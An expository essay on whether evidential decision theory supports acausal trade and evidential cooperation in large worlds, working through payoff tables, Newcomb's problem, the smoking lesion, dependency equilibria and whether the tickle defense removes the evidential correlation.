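# Evidential decision theory's case for acausal trade, and whether self-knowledge screens it off

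## Acausal deals, evidential expected utility and screening off

Acausal trade is mutually beneficial conduct between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other. Each does something the other wants, with no contract and no way of checking afterwards whether the other did its part. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, and whether it works depends on an old dispute in that field. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, so an act can be worth choosing merely because it is evidence of a good outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. A follower of CDT therefore has no reason to keep a deal with a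 partner it cannot affect, but a follower of EDT may have one if its own choice is evidence about the partner's. It is hard to determine whether the choice is still evidence once the agent knows why it is making it.

A small example is enough to carry the whole dispute. Two agents each decide whether to comply with a deal or to refuse. Complying costs an agent 1 unit of utility, and the partner's compliance is worth 4 to it. Neither can observe or affect the other's choice at any time. These are the payoffs to one of the agents:

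| | Partner complies | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | 3 | −1 |
| **Agent refuses** | 4 | 0 |

The partner faces the same table with the roles swapped, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 3 if both comply and 0 if both refuse, but each gets 1 more by refusing, whatever the other does.

A partner whom the agent can never meet can still do something worth 4 to it, because agents can care about places they will never see. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, imagines an agent who wants only to reduce suffering but lives where little remains, so that further effort gains it 1. It could instead create a society of happy, artistic, curious beings, which would be worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who values art and interestingness lives in a world already full of both and could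 easily relieve a great deal of suffering. Each can serve the other's values at little loss to its own. Oesterheld's proposal, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), is that agents in this position should benefit the values of distant, similar reasoners, because doing so is evidence that those reasoners benefit theirs.

### Similarity and prediction

In ECL, one agent's choice is evidence about another's because the two reason similarly, even though no signal passes between them. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for this kind of cooperation. Twenty people each receive a letter and answer C or D without conferring. Each C gives the other nineteen people $2 each, and each D gives the sender $5. If everyone answers D, each gets $5, and if everyone answers C, each gets $38. If the other nineteen are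 exact copies of one participant, deciding deterministically in identical surroundings, their answers cannot differ from that participant's, who is in effect choosing between $38 and $5. Small differences, such as one letter being set in Times New Roman and another in Arial, leave the correlation nearly intact. It weakens as the differences grow and begin to affect the reasoning itself.

Oesterheld does not claim that ordinary people meet this condition. He writes that even with such a letter, he would not think his decision settled the others' with near certainty. He considers a very large universe because it would contain so many agents that even weak correlations with each of them could add up.

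Correlation can also come from prediction, even between agents that do not resemble each other. The entry *acausal trade* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, describes two agents with different makeups and goals, each of whom cooperates because it knows that the other can predict its behaviour very well. An agent gains nothing by backing out at the last moment if its partner predicts well enough to have foreseen it. In Oesterheld's account, each side adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. This creates a loop, because the first agent must work out what the second will do, which requires working out what the first will do, and so on. Logicians have shown that programs with access to each other's source code can sometimes escape the loop, but the requirements are demanding, and Oesterheld notes that people usually discuss this kind of trade only for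 superintelligent AIs.

Many writers reserve the term "acausal trade" for this second, prediction-based kind. The wider sense, which is the useful one for comparing the arguments, also includes ECL. It is unclear how sharp the line between the two kinds is. In the discussion under *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of questions and answers about ECL, a commenter objected that similarity needs recursive reasoning too. If an agent resembles its partner in everything except that it is acting on ECL and the partner is not, that difference might break the correlation on which the agent relies. The agent therefore has to ask whether the correlation holds even given that it is taking the correlation into account. A co-author admitted to being confused about the exact relationship, but offered the rule of thumb that in ECL the agent's choice correlates directly with the partner's choice,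 while in prediction-based trade it correlates with the partner's prediction of it. The co-author also suggested that learning a lot about one's partner helps in prediction-based trade and hurts in ECL. The two kinds may therefore fare differently as the parties learn more.

### The two formulas

EDT scores an act *A* by going through the possible outcomes *O* and weighting the utility of each by its probability given that the agent performs *A*:

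V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

For the deal, let *p* be the probability that the partner complies given that the agent complies, and *q* the probability that the partner complies given that the agent refuses. Then

V(comply) = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

V(refuse) = 4q

If the partner is an exact copy of the agent, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so complying has an expected utility of 3 and refusing has 0. If the partner is a stranger whose choice is unrelated to the agent's, *p* equals *q* and refusing is better by 1. Between these extremes, complying is better when *p* exceeds *q* by more than a quarter.

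CDT uses a different set of probabilities. It divides the possibilities into states *S* that the act has no influence over, and it leaves their probabilities alone when it moves from one act to another:

CEU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A and S)

If *r* is the agent's overall probability that the partner complies, then complying scores 4r − 1 and refusing scores 4r. Refusing is better by 1 whether or not the partner complies, and the agent cannot change what the partner does. Refusing therefore dominates complying, and CDT recommends it for any value of *r*.

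The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same contrast in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious". The conditional probability that one twin cooperates given that the other does is high. But because the twins are isolated from each other, the causal probability that the first would cooperate if the second did is just the unconditional probability that the first cooperates.

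Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an example where everyone agrees that dominance reasoning misleads. A student notices that she would have more fun not studying, whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is that passing depends on studying. Suppose her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, and her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has −0.6. CDT and EDT both reject her argument because they accept dominance only where the states are independent of the acts, but they require different kinds of independence. CDT requires that the act not influence the state, which is true in the acausal deal. EDT requires that the act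 not be evidence about the state, which is false when the partner is similar, so an evidential theorist thinks the dominance argument for refusing the deal repeats the student's error.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The best-known case of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds £1,000, and an opaque box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. In Schwarz's version, the chooser is 95% confident of finding the million if she takes one box and 5% confident if she takes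 two. EDT then values taking one box at £950,000 and taking both at £51,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already in place and the second box adds £1,000 either way.

Philosophers have never settled the matter. Oesterheld cites a survey of the profession, published by David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2014, in which about 30% favoured two boxes and about 20% favoured one. Specialists in decision theory leaned more towards two. Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue from counterexamples that the causal dominance principle is false, but defend taking both boxes on other grounds. So even people who might refuse the 1-and-4 deal can challenge the simple argument for refusing it.

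Newcomb's problem resembles a deal with a partner who predicts, and people who like one-boxing tend to find that an encouraging comparison. The smoking lesion is a less welcome relative. In this story, which is false of real tobacco, smoking does not cause cancer. An inherited condition causes cancer and also causes people to smoke. Schwarz points out that tobacco companies once promoted an explanation of this type for the statistics that worried their customers. Take a person who would enjoy smoking a little and dreads cancer much more: smoking without cancer is worth 1 to her, neither is worth 0, smoking with cancer is worth −9, and cancer without the pleasure of smoking is worth −10. Suppose that her probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Then

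V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

So EDT apparently implies that she should give up a harmless pleasure because indulging in it would be bad news about her genes. Most people find this absurd. Cases where a hidden condition causes both an act and a harm, but the act does not cause the harm, are called medical Newcomb problems. They are a difficulty for defenders of acausal deals because abstaining from the cigarette and complying with the deal seem to have the same rationale. In both, the agent accepts a small but certain loss because of what its act indicates. Anyone who wants to keep the deal and still smoke has to find a difference between the two cases.

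### Screening off

The search for a difference usually starts with what else the agent knows. A fact *T* screens off an act *A* from a state *S* when, once *T* is known, the act gives no further evidence about the state:

P(S | A and T) = P(S | not-A and T)

(Both sides need to be defined, so *T* must leave some probability for *A* and some for not-*A*.)

Screening off can hold in a population with exactly the smoker's numbers above. For example, in a population of 1,000, 500 people might have the condition. All of them crave cigarettes and will get cancer, and nobody else has the craving or gets cancer. Of the 500 people with the craving, 400 smoke, and of the 500 without it, 100 smoke. So 400 of the 500 smokers get cancer, as do 100 of the 500 abstainers, which gives the 80% and 20% in the calculation. But everyone with the craving gets cancer and nobody without it does, whether or not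 they smoke. The craving therefore screens off smoking from cancer, even though smoking is a strong sign of cancer across the whole population.

Under EDT, a member of this population should use her own credences, that is, her degrees of belief given everything she knows when she chooses, including whether she has a craving. The frequencies of 80% and 20% are accurate, and they would be the right guide for an insurance company that knew only whether she smoked, but they are not her conditional credences. Anyone who argues that EDT forbids smoking because smokers get cancer more often has overlooked this difference.

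Conversely, one agent's decision can be evidence about another's even when observed frequencies show no correlation between them. Oesterheld notes that if we watched two similar agents make the same decision every time, we would find no statistical correlation between their decisions. (Correlation requires some variation.) Seeing one of them cooperate would still be good reason to expect the other to cooperate. This matters for acausal deals because the partners can't be observed, so nobody can collect statistics on them. An agent's credence that its partner will comply has to rest on an argument about how the two of them reason. That makes it less secure than a measured frequency and more easily changed by anything else the agent learns.

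In an example from Oesterheld, a participant in the twenty-person game is about to mail a card marked C when a postal worker tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will answer D. The worker's colleagues have bet on these replies for years and have become almost perfect at predicting them. If the forecast is much better evidence than her own choice, she should expect about the same number of cooperators whether she mails C or D. Her choice then loses its evidential value, so EDT no longer gives her a reason to cooperate, even though she is as similar to the other players as before.

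In the post office case, the damaging knowledge is about the other players, while in the smoking lesion it is about the smoker herself. An agent in an acausal deal could hardly avoid having this second kind of knowledge, since it can examine its own motives. Defenders of EDT rely on such self-knowledge in the tickle defense, which says that whatever hidden condition inclines a person to smoke does so through a desire she can notice, and that noticing it screens off the act from the condition. If the defense works, it spares EDT from giving the embarrassing advice not to smoke, but it may also remove EDT's reason to comply with acausal deals. Let *T* be everything that the agent in the 1-and-4 deal knows about its own beliefs, desires and reasons. The question is whether, given *T*, the partner is still more likely to comply if the agent complies than if it refuses. If the two probabilities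 are equal, complying only loses the agent 1.

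## Why an evidential reasoner keeps an acausal deal

If some correlation does remain once the agent has taken account of everything it knows, EDT gives an exact rule for when to act on it. Let *b* be what the partner's compliance is worth to the agent, and *c* what complying costs the agent. With *p* and *q* standing, as before, for the partner's probability of complying if the agent complies and if it refuses,

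V(comply) = bp − c

V(refuse) = bq

and complying is better exactly when

b × (p − q) > c

The difference *p* − *q* is the evidential gap. An agent should comply when the benefit times this gap exceeds the cost. For the deal with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, the gap must exceed 1/4. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, complying is worth 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6 and refusing is worth 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The partner's overall reliability does not appear in this rule. A partner who is certain to comply if the agent does, and 80% likely to comply if it doesn't, will very probably comply. But the gap is only 0.2, so refusing has a higher expected value (3.2) than complying (3). Another partner might comply with probability 0.3 if the agent complies and never if it refuses. That partner probably won't comply, yet complying still has a higher expected value (0.2) than refusing (0). An agent who kept deals only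 with partners likely to keep theirs would choose wrongly in both cases by EDT's standards.

The case for complying is most persuasive when the gap is 1. An agent gets 4 only if it refuses while its partner complies, and −1 only if it complies while its partner refuses. Neither can happen if the partner is an exact copy in identical surroundings. The dominance argument for refusing relies on 4 being better than 3 and 0 being better than −1, but the agent knows that 4 and −1 are impossible.

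### The other prisoner as a predictor

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that complying because one's partner is similar is the same thing as taking one box. He gave two isolated prisoners the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Each may take a thousand dollars from a transparent box, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on another person's choice instead of on a prediction.

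Lewis then argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, provided the choice has no influence on it, and that nobody even has to make a prediction. A machine could run some process whose outcome would justify one, and release the money automatically. The ideal process is a simulation that puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of the situation to see whether it takes the thousand. The replica of the chooser might be an atom-by-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it might be a bad one. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

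EDT often recommends declining the thousand even when the replica is unreliable. Lewis averaged the agent's credence that the replica will match its choice if it takes the thousand and its credence that the replica will match if it declines. EDT recommends declining when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the average has to exceed 0.5005. This is equivalent to the compliance rule, because the average equals (1 + p − q)/2 and so exceeds the threshold when p − q exceeds *r*, which is one in a thousand here. In the 1-and-4 deal, *r* is 1/4, so the average would have to exceed 0.625. Anyone who objects that people are too different for this reasoning to apply therefore has to specify how different they are and what the stakes are.

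Lewis rejected the conclusion. He would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were, because taking it is the dominant choice. But his argument shows that a person's views on the two problems should match. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers usually find the million should also comply when their partner is like-minded, because those who comply usually have partners who do the same. One-boxers' taunt to two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", applies here too. Lewis noted that partners can be alike in being prone to the same sorts of irrationality, not only in reasoning well.

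Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis should have been persuaded by his own points. Leslie imagined having a double in the other half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone the right way here, because his double is bound to throw one too. He called this "quasi-causing" and admitted that it isn't true causation, but considered it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. His example applies Lewis's reasoning about prisoners to a distant part of the universe, as Oesterheld later would, but it still relies on a perfect double.

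### The argument from common reasoning

Rational agents might also reach the same decision because they are rational. Hofstadter tried this idea on twenty friends in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Each friend chose C or D without consulting anyone, and that choice counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, both friends earned $3 if they both chose C and $1 if they both chose D. If they chose differently, the one who chose D earned $5 and the other earned nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if all chose C, and $19 if all chose D.

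Hofstadter argued that if reasoning can determine an answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one, just as every pupil who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. Perfectly rational players will therefore all answer C or all answer D. A player who realises this answers C, because she gets $57 if everyone answers C and $19 if everyone answers D. To show that her choice doesn't affect the other answers, Hofstadter imagined them already written down in sealed envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now expects to find 39 in the other envelopes, but she doesn't think their contents have changed. Likewise, a player who switches from D to C changes only her expectation of what the others have written. The probabilities *p* and *q* represent her expectations under the two choices.

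Fourteen of the friends answered D and six answered C, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15 each. Some of the six had reasons unrelated to the argument. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who answered D, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that he was typical, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that D would pay more against that many cooperators. He had treated his own leanings as evidence about the others, but he held that estimate fixed while he compared the two answers. This amounts to setting *p* equal to *q*, in which case D always pays more.

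The result suggests that anyone who put *p* near 1 and *q* near 0 for this group would have been overconfident, but it does not measure the gap, because a single tally of answers can't show what each player should have expected conditional on the answer she didn't give. Hofstadter's argument requires players who are rational, expect the others to be rational, expect the others to expect this, and so on. They must also not know yet which answer is rational, since a player who was already sure that it was D would no longer seriously consider the possibility that everyone answers C. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the similarity of the players' decision procedures, which comes in degrees, and he treats common rationality as a case of perfect correlation.

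His version of the game, in which a C gives each of the other nineteen players $2 and a D gives the sender $5, also has simpler payoffs. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Let *p* now be the probability that any given other player answers C if the agent does, and *q* the probability that this player answers C if the agent answers D. Then

V(C) = 19 × 2 × p = 38p

V(D) = 38q + 5

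C is better when the gap exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13, which means that answering C has to raise the expected number of other cooperators by more than two and a half. A player who thinks each of the others is 50% likely to cooperate if she does and 30% likely if she doesn't expects $19 from C and $16.40 from D.

The agent can use a single threshold, comparing benefit times gap with cost, only if a partner's compliance is worth the same to it whether or not it complies itself. This is true in Oesterheld's game and in the 1-and-4 deal, but not in Hofstadter's game, where C brings an expected 3*p* dollars from each opponent and D brings 1 + 4*q*. With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0, C is worth $1.50 and D is worth $1. With *p* at 1 and *q* at 0.5, the gap is still 0.5, but C and D are both worth $3.

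A player might hope to exploit the argument by defecting while the others follow it. Oesterheld considers a player named Dennis, who proposes that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. The other players don't care how much Dennis earns, but they have the same reason to favour themselves as he does. His plan is therefore evidence that other players are making exceptions for themselves.

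### Adding up weak correlations

When an agent has many partners, it can apply the rule by adding up what each of them contributes. If partner *i*'s compliance is worth bᵢ and the gap for that partner is gᵢ, the agent should comply when

Σ bᵢ × gᵢ > c

The donation game is a case with nineteen equal terms. With only two or three players, donating would not pay, because even perfect correlation would return at most $4 for the $5 given up.

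Oesterheld uses the sum to answer the worry that hardly anyone in the universe is a close copy of anyone else. He allows that 99.99% of agents may be uncorrelated with the agent's choice. They don't change the sum, even if some of them receive benefits that they never return. If a billion correlated agents are left, and the agent's own compliance raises its estimate of the probability that each of them complies by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more of them to comply.

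But those ten million matter to the agent only as far as they advance its own values. In a separate calculation, Oesterheld imagines *n* perfectly correlated agents with unrelated goals. Each can either gain *u* for itself or give *v* to each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all give, each can expect to receive n × (k/n) × v, or *kv*, so giving is better when *kv* exceeds *u*. The number of agents cancels out because a larger group has more givers but also more potential recipients. If the gap in this model were 1% instead of 100%, the expected return would fall to roughly a hundredth of *kv*, whatever the group's size. Large numbers compensate for weak correlation only if a great deal of help goes to the same values. That could happen if many agents share a value system and care about its success everywhere, although the agent would then also have to count what the others who share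 its values give up.

Adding up also assumes that one partner's help does not make another's redundant. Oesterheld thinks this is more plausible for distant agents than for neighbours, because distant agents' actions don't interact, but he gives an exception. Someone who wants the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, to be settled at least once somewhere in the universe gains nothing from a second proof.

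Other voters are an everyday example of weakly correlated partners. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers a voter whose favourite candidate is almost certain to win her state. Her vote will not change the result there, but it may be evidence that similar people are voting in states where the race is close. The paper cites psychological research in which people estimated more accurately how common a response was in a larger group when they were also asked how they would respond themselves. This is a reason to think that people's choices are evidence about other people, but it doesn't settle whether a person's choice still gives her such evidence once she has examined her own motives.

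The voter's choice might also be bad news, since whatever brings her to the polls could bring out the other side, so some gaps could be negative. Oesterheld doubts that this would undermine cooperation between distant agents, because learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise his estimate of how many do so, if only slightly. There is also a mathematical limit on disagreement. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. The variance of the total number of cooperators cannot be negative, so the covariance between two agents' choices, averaged over all pairs in a group of *n*, is never below −1/(4(n − 1)). It can be as high as 1/4. For a typical agent in a large group, the covariances with all the others can therefore add up to a much larger positive total than negative one. An eccentric agent could still tend to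 choose the opposite of most others.

### Whether this is a Pascal's mugging

Oesterheld accepts that multiplying a small gap by an enormous number of partners resembles the arithmetic of Pascal's mugging, but he denies that ECL is usually a case of this kind. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it outweighs the loss. Most people think handing over the wallet would be a mistake. The victim will almost certainly get nothing, whereas the cooperator has a vast number of small, nearly independent chances of success and will almost certainly succeed in some cases. Oesterheld compares this with a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. One can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue balls.

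The comparison depends on the other agents' choices being mostly independent of one another, as he acknowledges. Suppose each of the billion others complies with probability 0.505 if the agent complies and 0.495 if it refuses. If their choices are otherwise independent, the number of compliers will almost certainly be within a hundred thousand of 505 million if the agent complies and of 495 million if it refuses, so the extra ten million are practically guaranteed. But the same one-percentage-point gap could also reflect a 1% credence that all billion reason exactly as the agent does, and a 99% credence that their choices are unconnected with its own. The expected number of extra compliers is still ten million, but they are no longer practically guaranteed. If the 1% credence were one in a billion instead, the case would look very much like a mugging.

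Strict independence is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent is an ordinary member of the group. If every pair of members has a gap of 1%, the others' choices vary together too. The standard deviation of the number of compliers is then around 50 million if compliance is about as likely as not, compared with about 16,000 under independence. Ten million extra compliers would be a modest shift within that wide range of possible totals, far from guaranteed but also far more likely than one in a billion.

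EDT ranks all these cases equally, provided that each complier adds the same benefit, because its ranking depends only on expected utility. Oesterheld's denial therefore matters mostly to people who are reluctant to stake much on small probabilities, and for them it matters where the small probability comes from. Uncertainty about individual partners averages out over a billion of them, but uncertainty about whether similar reasoning produces any evidential gap does not, because it applies to every partner at once.

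### Equilibria with correlated choices

The calculations so far take one agent's point of view, but its partners are calculating too. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of acts in which no player could do better by changing its act while the others keep theirs. In the 1-and-4 deal, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to refuse. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed a different kind of equilibrium to make sense of cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in a later paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, explain that it keeps the usual assumption that the players' choices are causally independent but drops the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

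A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' acts in which every act with positive probability is optimal, conditional on the player's performing it. Mutual compliance qualifies as a limit of other distributions. If there is a 99% probability that both agents in the deal comply and a 1% probability that both refuse, complying has a conditional expected utility of 3 and refusing has 0. This distribution is not an equilibrium, because refusing has positive probability without being optimal. As the 1% shrinks towards zero, the two utilities stay the same, and in the limit both agents are certain to comply. The definition counts this limit as an equilibrium. It uses a limit because, if refusing simply had probability zero, there would be no conditional probability of what the partner does if the agent refuses. An equilibrium can also leave both acts with positive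 probability, but only if they are equally good, which in this deal requires a gap of exactly 1/4.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends the idea to players who are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. In one example, each player has one of two value systems, with equal probability. A cooperative act produces 2 units for each value system, while a selfish act produces 3 for the player's own and none for the other. Players who share a value system always act alike. With only one other player, cooperating is worth at most 4 and acting selfishly is worth at least 4.5, so acting selfishly is better even if the players' acts are perfectly correlated. With ten others and perfect correlation, cooperating is worth 22 and acting selfishly is worth 18, and universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

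Treutlein also generalised a theorem of Spohn's, showing that any definite plan that leaves every player at least as well off as in a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. His proof constructs beliefs under which a player who departs from the plan should expect the others to be following the Nash equilibrium instead, so nobody wants to depart. Evidential reasoners could therefore all cooperate without any of them making a mistake by their own standards, but the proof gives them no reason to hold those beliefs. Mutual refusal is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one, and if the players regard their choices as independent, the Nash equilibria are the only dependency equilibria.

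Treutlein's model assumes that all the players share the same beliefs about how their choices are related. He calls this assumption too restrictive unless some mechanism, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, brings those beliefs about. Parties to a prediction-based trade might simulate each other, but the distant partners in ECL neither interact repeatedly nor simulate each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, recovers Spohn's equilibria within its own framework by adding a correlation device, a source of signals on which the players can base their choices. Agents who have never been in contact can't count on having such a device either.

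Spohn, who had long defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, wanted to give his equilibria a causal basis. According to Treutlein, Spohn attributes the dependence between the players' choices to their earlier interactions, which act as a common cause. The agents in ECL have never interacted, so the dependence has to come from the similarity of their decision procedures and situations. Treutlein leaves open whether to regard it as a logical dependence, which needs no common cause, or to treat the similarity itself as an abstract common cause. If it is a common cause, the deal has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and an agent that can observe how that cause affects its own motives may learn nothing more from its choice.

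## The tickle defense: knowing one's motives removes the correlation

Evidential decision theorists developed the tickle defense for the smoking lesion and similar cases, not for acausal trade. The "tickle" is the desire through which the hidden condition causes the act. A smoker who has noticed her craving already knows whatever it indicates about her condition, so lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence about it.

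In the population of 1,000 described earlier, where craving and cancer always go together, a person who notices the craving should expect cancer whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −9 to her and abstaining −10. If she notices that she lacks the craving, smoking is worth 1 and abstaining 0. Smoking is better by 1 in both cases, because once she knows whether she has the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about cancer.

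*Egan and Agents*, a paper on how to repair EDT, takes a gentler example from the philosopher Huw Price. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migrainous state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine. The chocolate doesn't cause the migraine. A defender of EDT can agree that a sudden longing for chocolate should worry Coco. But if the state makes people eat chocolate only by making them long for it, eating it gives him no further reason to worry, and he may as well enjoy it.

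### What the agent has to know about itself

The tickle defense is easiest to make when a hidden condition causes a single telltale craving, but the condition could instead make a person slightly more impatient and slightly less afraid of illness, leaving her no one feeling to notice. Eells (1982), in *Rational Decision and Causality*, relied instead on the agent's knowledge of its beliefs and desires as a whole. If a rational agent chooses on the basis of these, a common cause can affect the choice only by affecting them, and an agent who knows them has already taken its influence into account. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, similarly describes the defense as the claim that sophisticated decision makers can break the correlation between acts and states by introspecting their beliefs and desires. If this is right, EDT agrees with CDT. Eells also developed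 a version called the metatickle defense, in which the agent keeps taking account of its tentative decisions as it deliberates.

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, states the argument with two premises. One is that the hidden condition produces the act through the agent's current beliefs and desires and in no other way. The other, which he calls transparency, is that the agent knows enough about those beliefs and desires for the act to be no further evidence about them. It follows that the act is no evidence about the condition either. Let *C* be the condition, *M* the agent's motives and *A* the act. If the condition affects the act only through the motives, then

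P(C | A) = Σ P(C | M) × P(M | A)

where the sum runs over the motives the agent might have. The act appears only in the last term, so it is evidence about the condition only insofar as it is evidence about the motives. An agent who already knows its motives gets the same value for every act. It doesn't need to know whether it has the condition.

Transparency is less demanding than complete self-knowledge, because an agent might be unable to list its desires and still learn nothing about them from its actions. Ahmed also limits the argument to realistic cases. A person who hears that a lesion causes smoking would reasonably suppose that the lesion works through desire, as addictive drugs do. She needn't be certain of this, and Ahmed calculates how confident she must be.

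An agent who can't identify its separate motives may still feel which choice they incline it toward overall. If a condition affects a choice only by strengthening or weakening this initial inclination, the inclination screens off the act from the condition just as a full list of motives would. But the agent has to know how strong the inclination is, not merely that it exists. Suppose everyone feels some urge to smoke. Half of them have the lesion and a strong urge, and 90% of this group smoke. The other half have no lesion and a mild urge, and 30% of them smoke. As before, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. A person who notices only that she has an urge should think the lesion 75% likely if she smokes and 12.5% likely if she abstains. With the earlier utilities, smoking is worth −6.5 and abstaining −1.25, so according to EDT she should abstain. If she can tell whether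 her urge is strong or mild, smoking is again better by 1.

### The chewing-gum case

Oesterheld discusses a case devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the suspicious act is actually good for people. One study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers have a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

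| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% | 8% |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum protects people whether or not they have the gene. Chewers die more often because the gene makes people both susceptible to abscesses and fond of gum. (The two studies can't both be exactly right, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%. The example still works if the overall rates are slightly less extreme.)

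Suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and 5% of abstainers do. About 85% of chewers then die of abscesses and about 15% of abstainers do, so a reader who treated these rates as her own conditional credences would give up gum and lose its protection. If she thinks she is 50% likely to have the gene whether or not she chews, her risk is 48.5% with gum and 55% without it. For any other fixed probability, chewing lowers her risk by between 3 and 10 percentage points.

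According to Oesterheld, whether she is justified in holding the probability fixed depends on how she thinks the gene leads to chewing. The people in the study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene probably gave them an intuitive desire for it. A reader of the study who decides by applying EDT to what she has read chooses for a different reason, and her choice need not be evidence about the gene. Oesterheld compares this with finding a wet lawn. If you know that a sprinkler has watered it, the wetness is no evidence that it has rained.

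This argument differs slightly from the one about craving, in which the smoker notices an effect of the lesion in herself and takes it into account. Here, the reader of the study finds another cause that explains her decision without the gene, even if the gene also gives her a taste for gum.

The comparison works only if the other cause is sufficient. Suppose rain has a probability of 30% and would certainly wet the lawn. If the sprinkler would also certainly wet it, a wet lawn leaves the probability of rain at 30%. If the sprinkler is faulty and wets the lawn only half the time, a wet lawn raises the probability of rain to about 46%. Likewise, if the reader is still undecided after reading the study and then chooses to chew gum because she is fond of it, her decision is some evidence that she has the gene. To remove this correlation, she would have to notice the fondness itself, as in the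 original tickle defense.

### The same reasoning applied to a deal

The tickle defense also applies to cases that don't involve disease. In an example with invented numbers, the two agents in the 1-and-4 deal share a disposition, perhaps because similar histories shaped them. With probability 0.5 both are friendly to trade, and otherwise both are averse to it. A friendly agent complies with probability 0.9 and an averse agent with probability 0.1. Given their disposition, their choices are independent.

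An agent who doesn't know its disposition learns about it by choosing. If it complies, it is 90% likely to be friendly, and its partner is friendly too. The probability that the partner complies is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the agent refuses, it is only 10% likely to be friendly, and the probability that the partner complies is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The evidential gap is 0.64, above the 0.25 that the deal requires. But an agent who has noticed that it is friendly expects its partner to comply with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so the gap is zero.

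| What the agent knows | Partner complies if agent complies | Partner complies if agent refuses | Value of complying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about its disposition** | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 0.72 |
| **That it is friendly** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| **That it is averse** | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Refusing is better by 1 whichever disposition the agent finds, so it can foresee that it will refuse once it examines its motives. Before looking, it values complying in ignorance at 2.28. If it looks and then refuses, it has an even chance of getting 3.6 or 0.4, for an expected value of 2. An EDT agent would therefore give up as much as 0.28 to avoid examining its motives, provided that the decision to avoid them is not evidence about its partner.

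The rates of 0.9 and 0.1 also describe agents who don't reason this way. Even a friendly partner will refuse too if it knows its own disposition and follows EDT. Each agent then gets 0 instead of 3.

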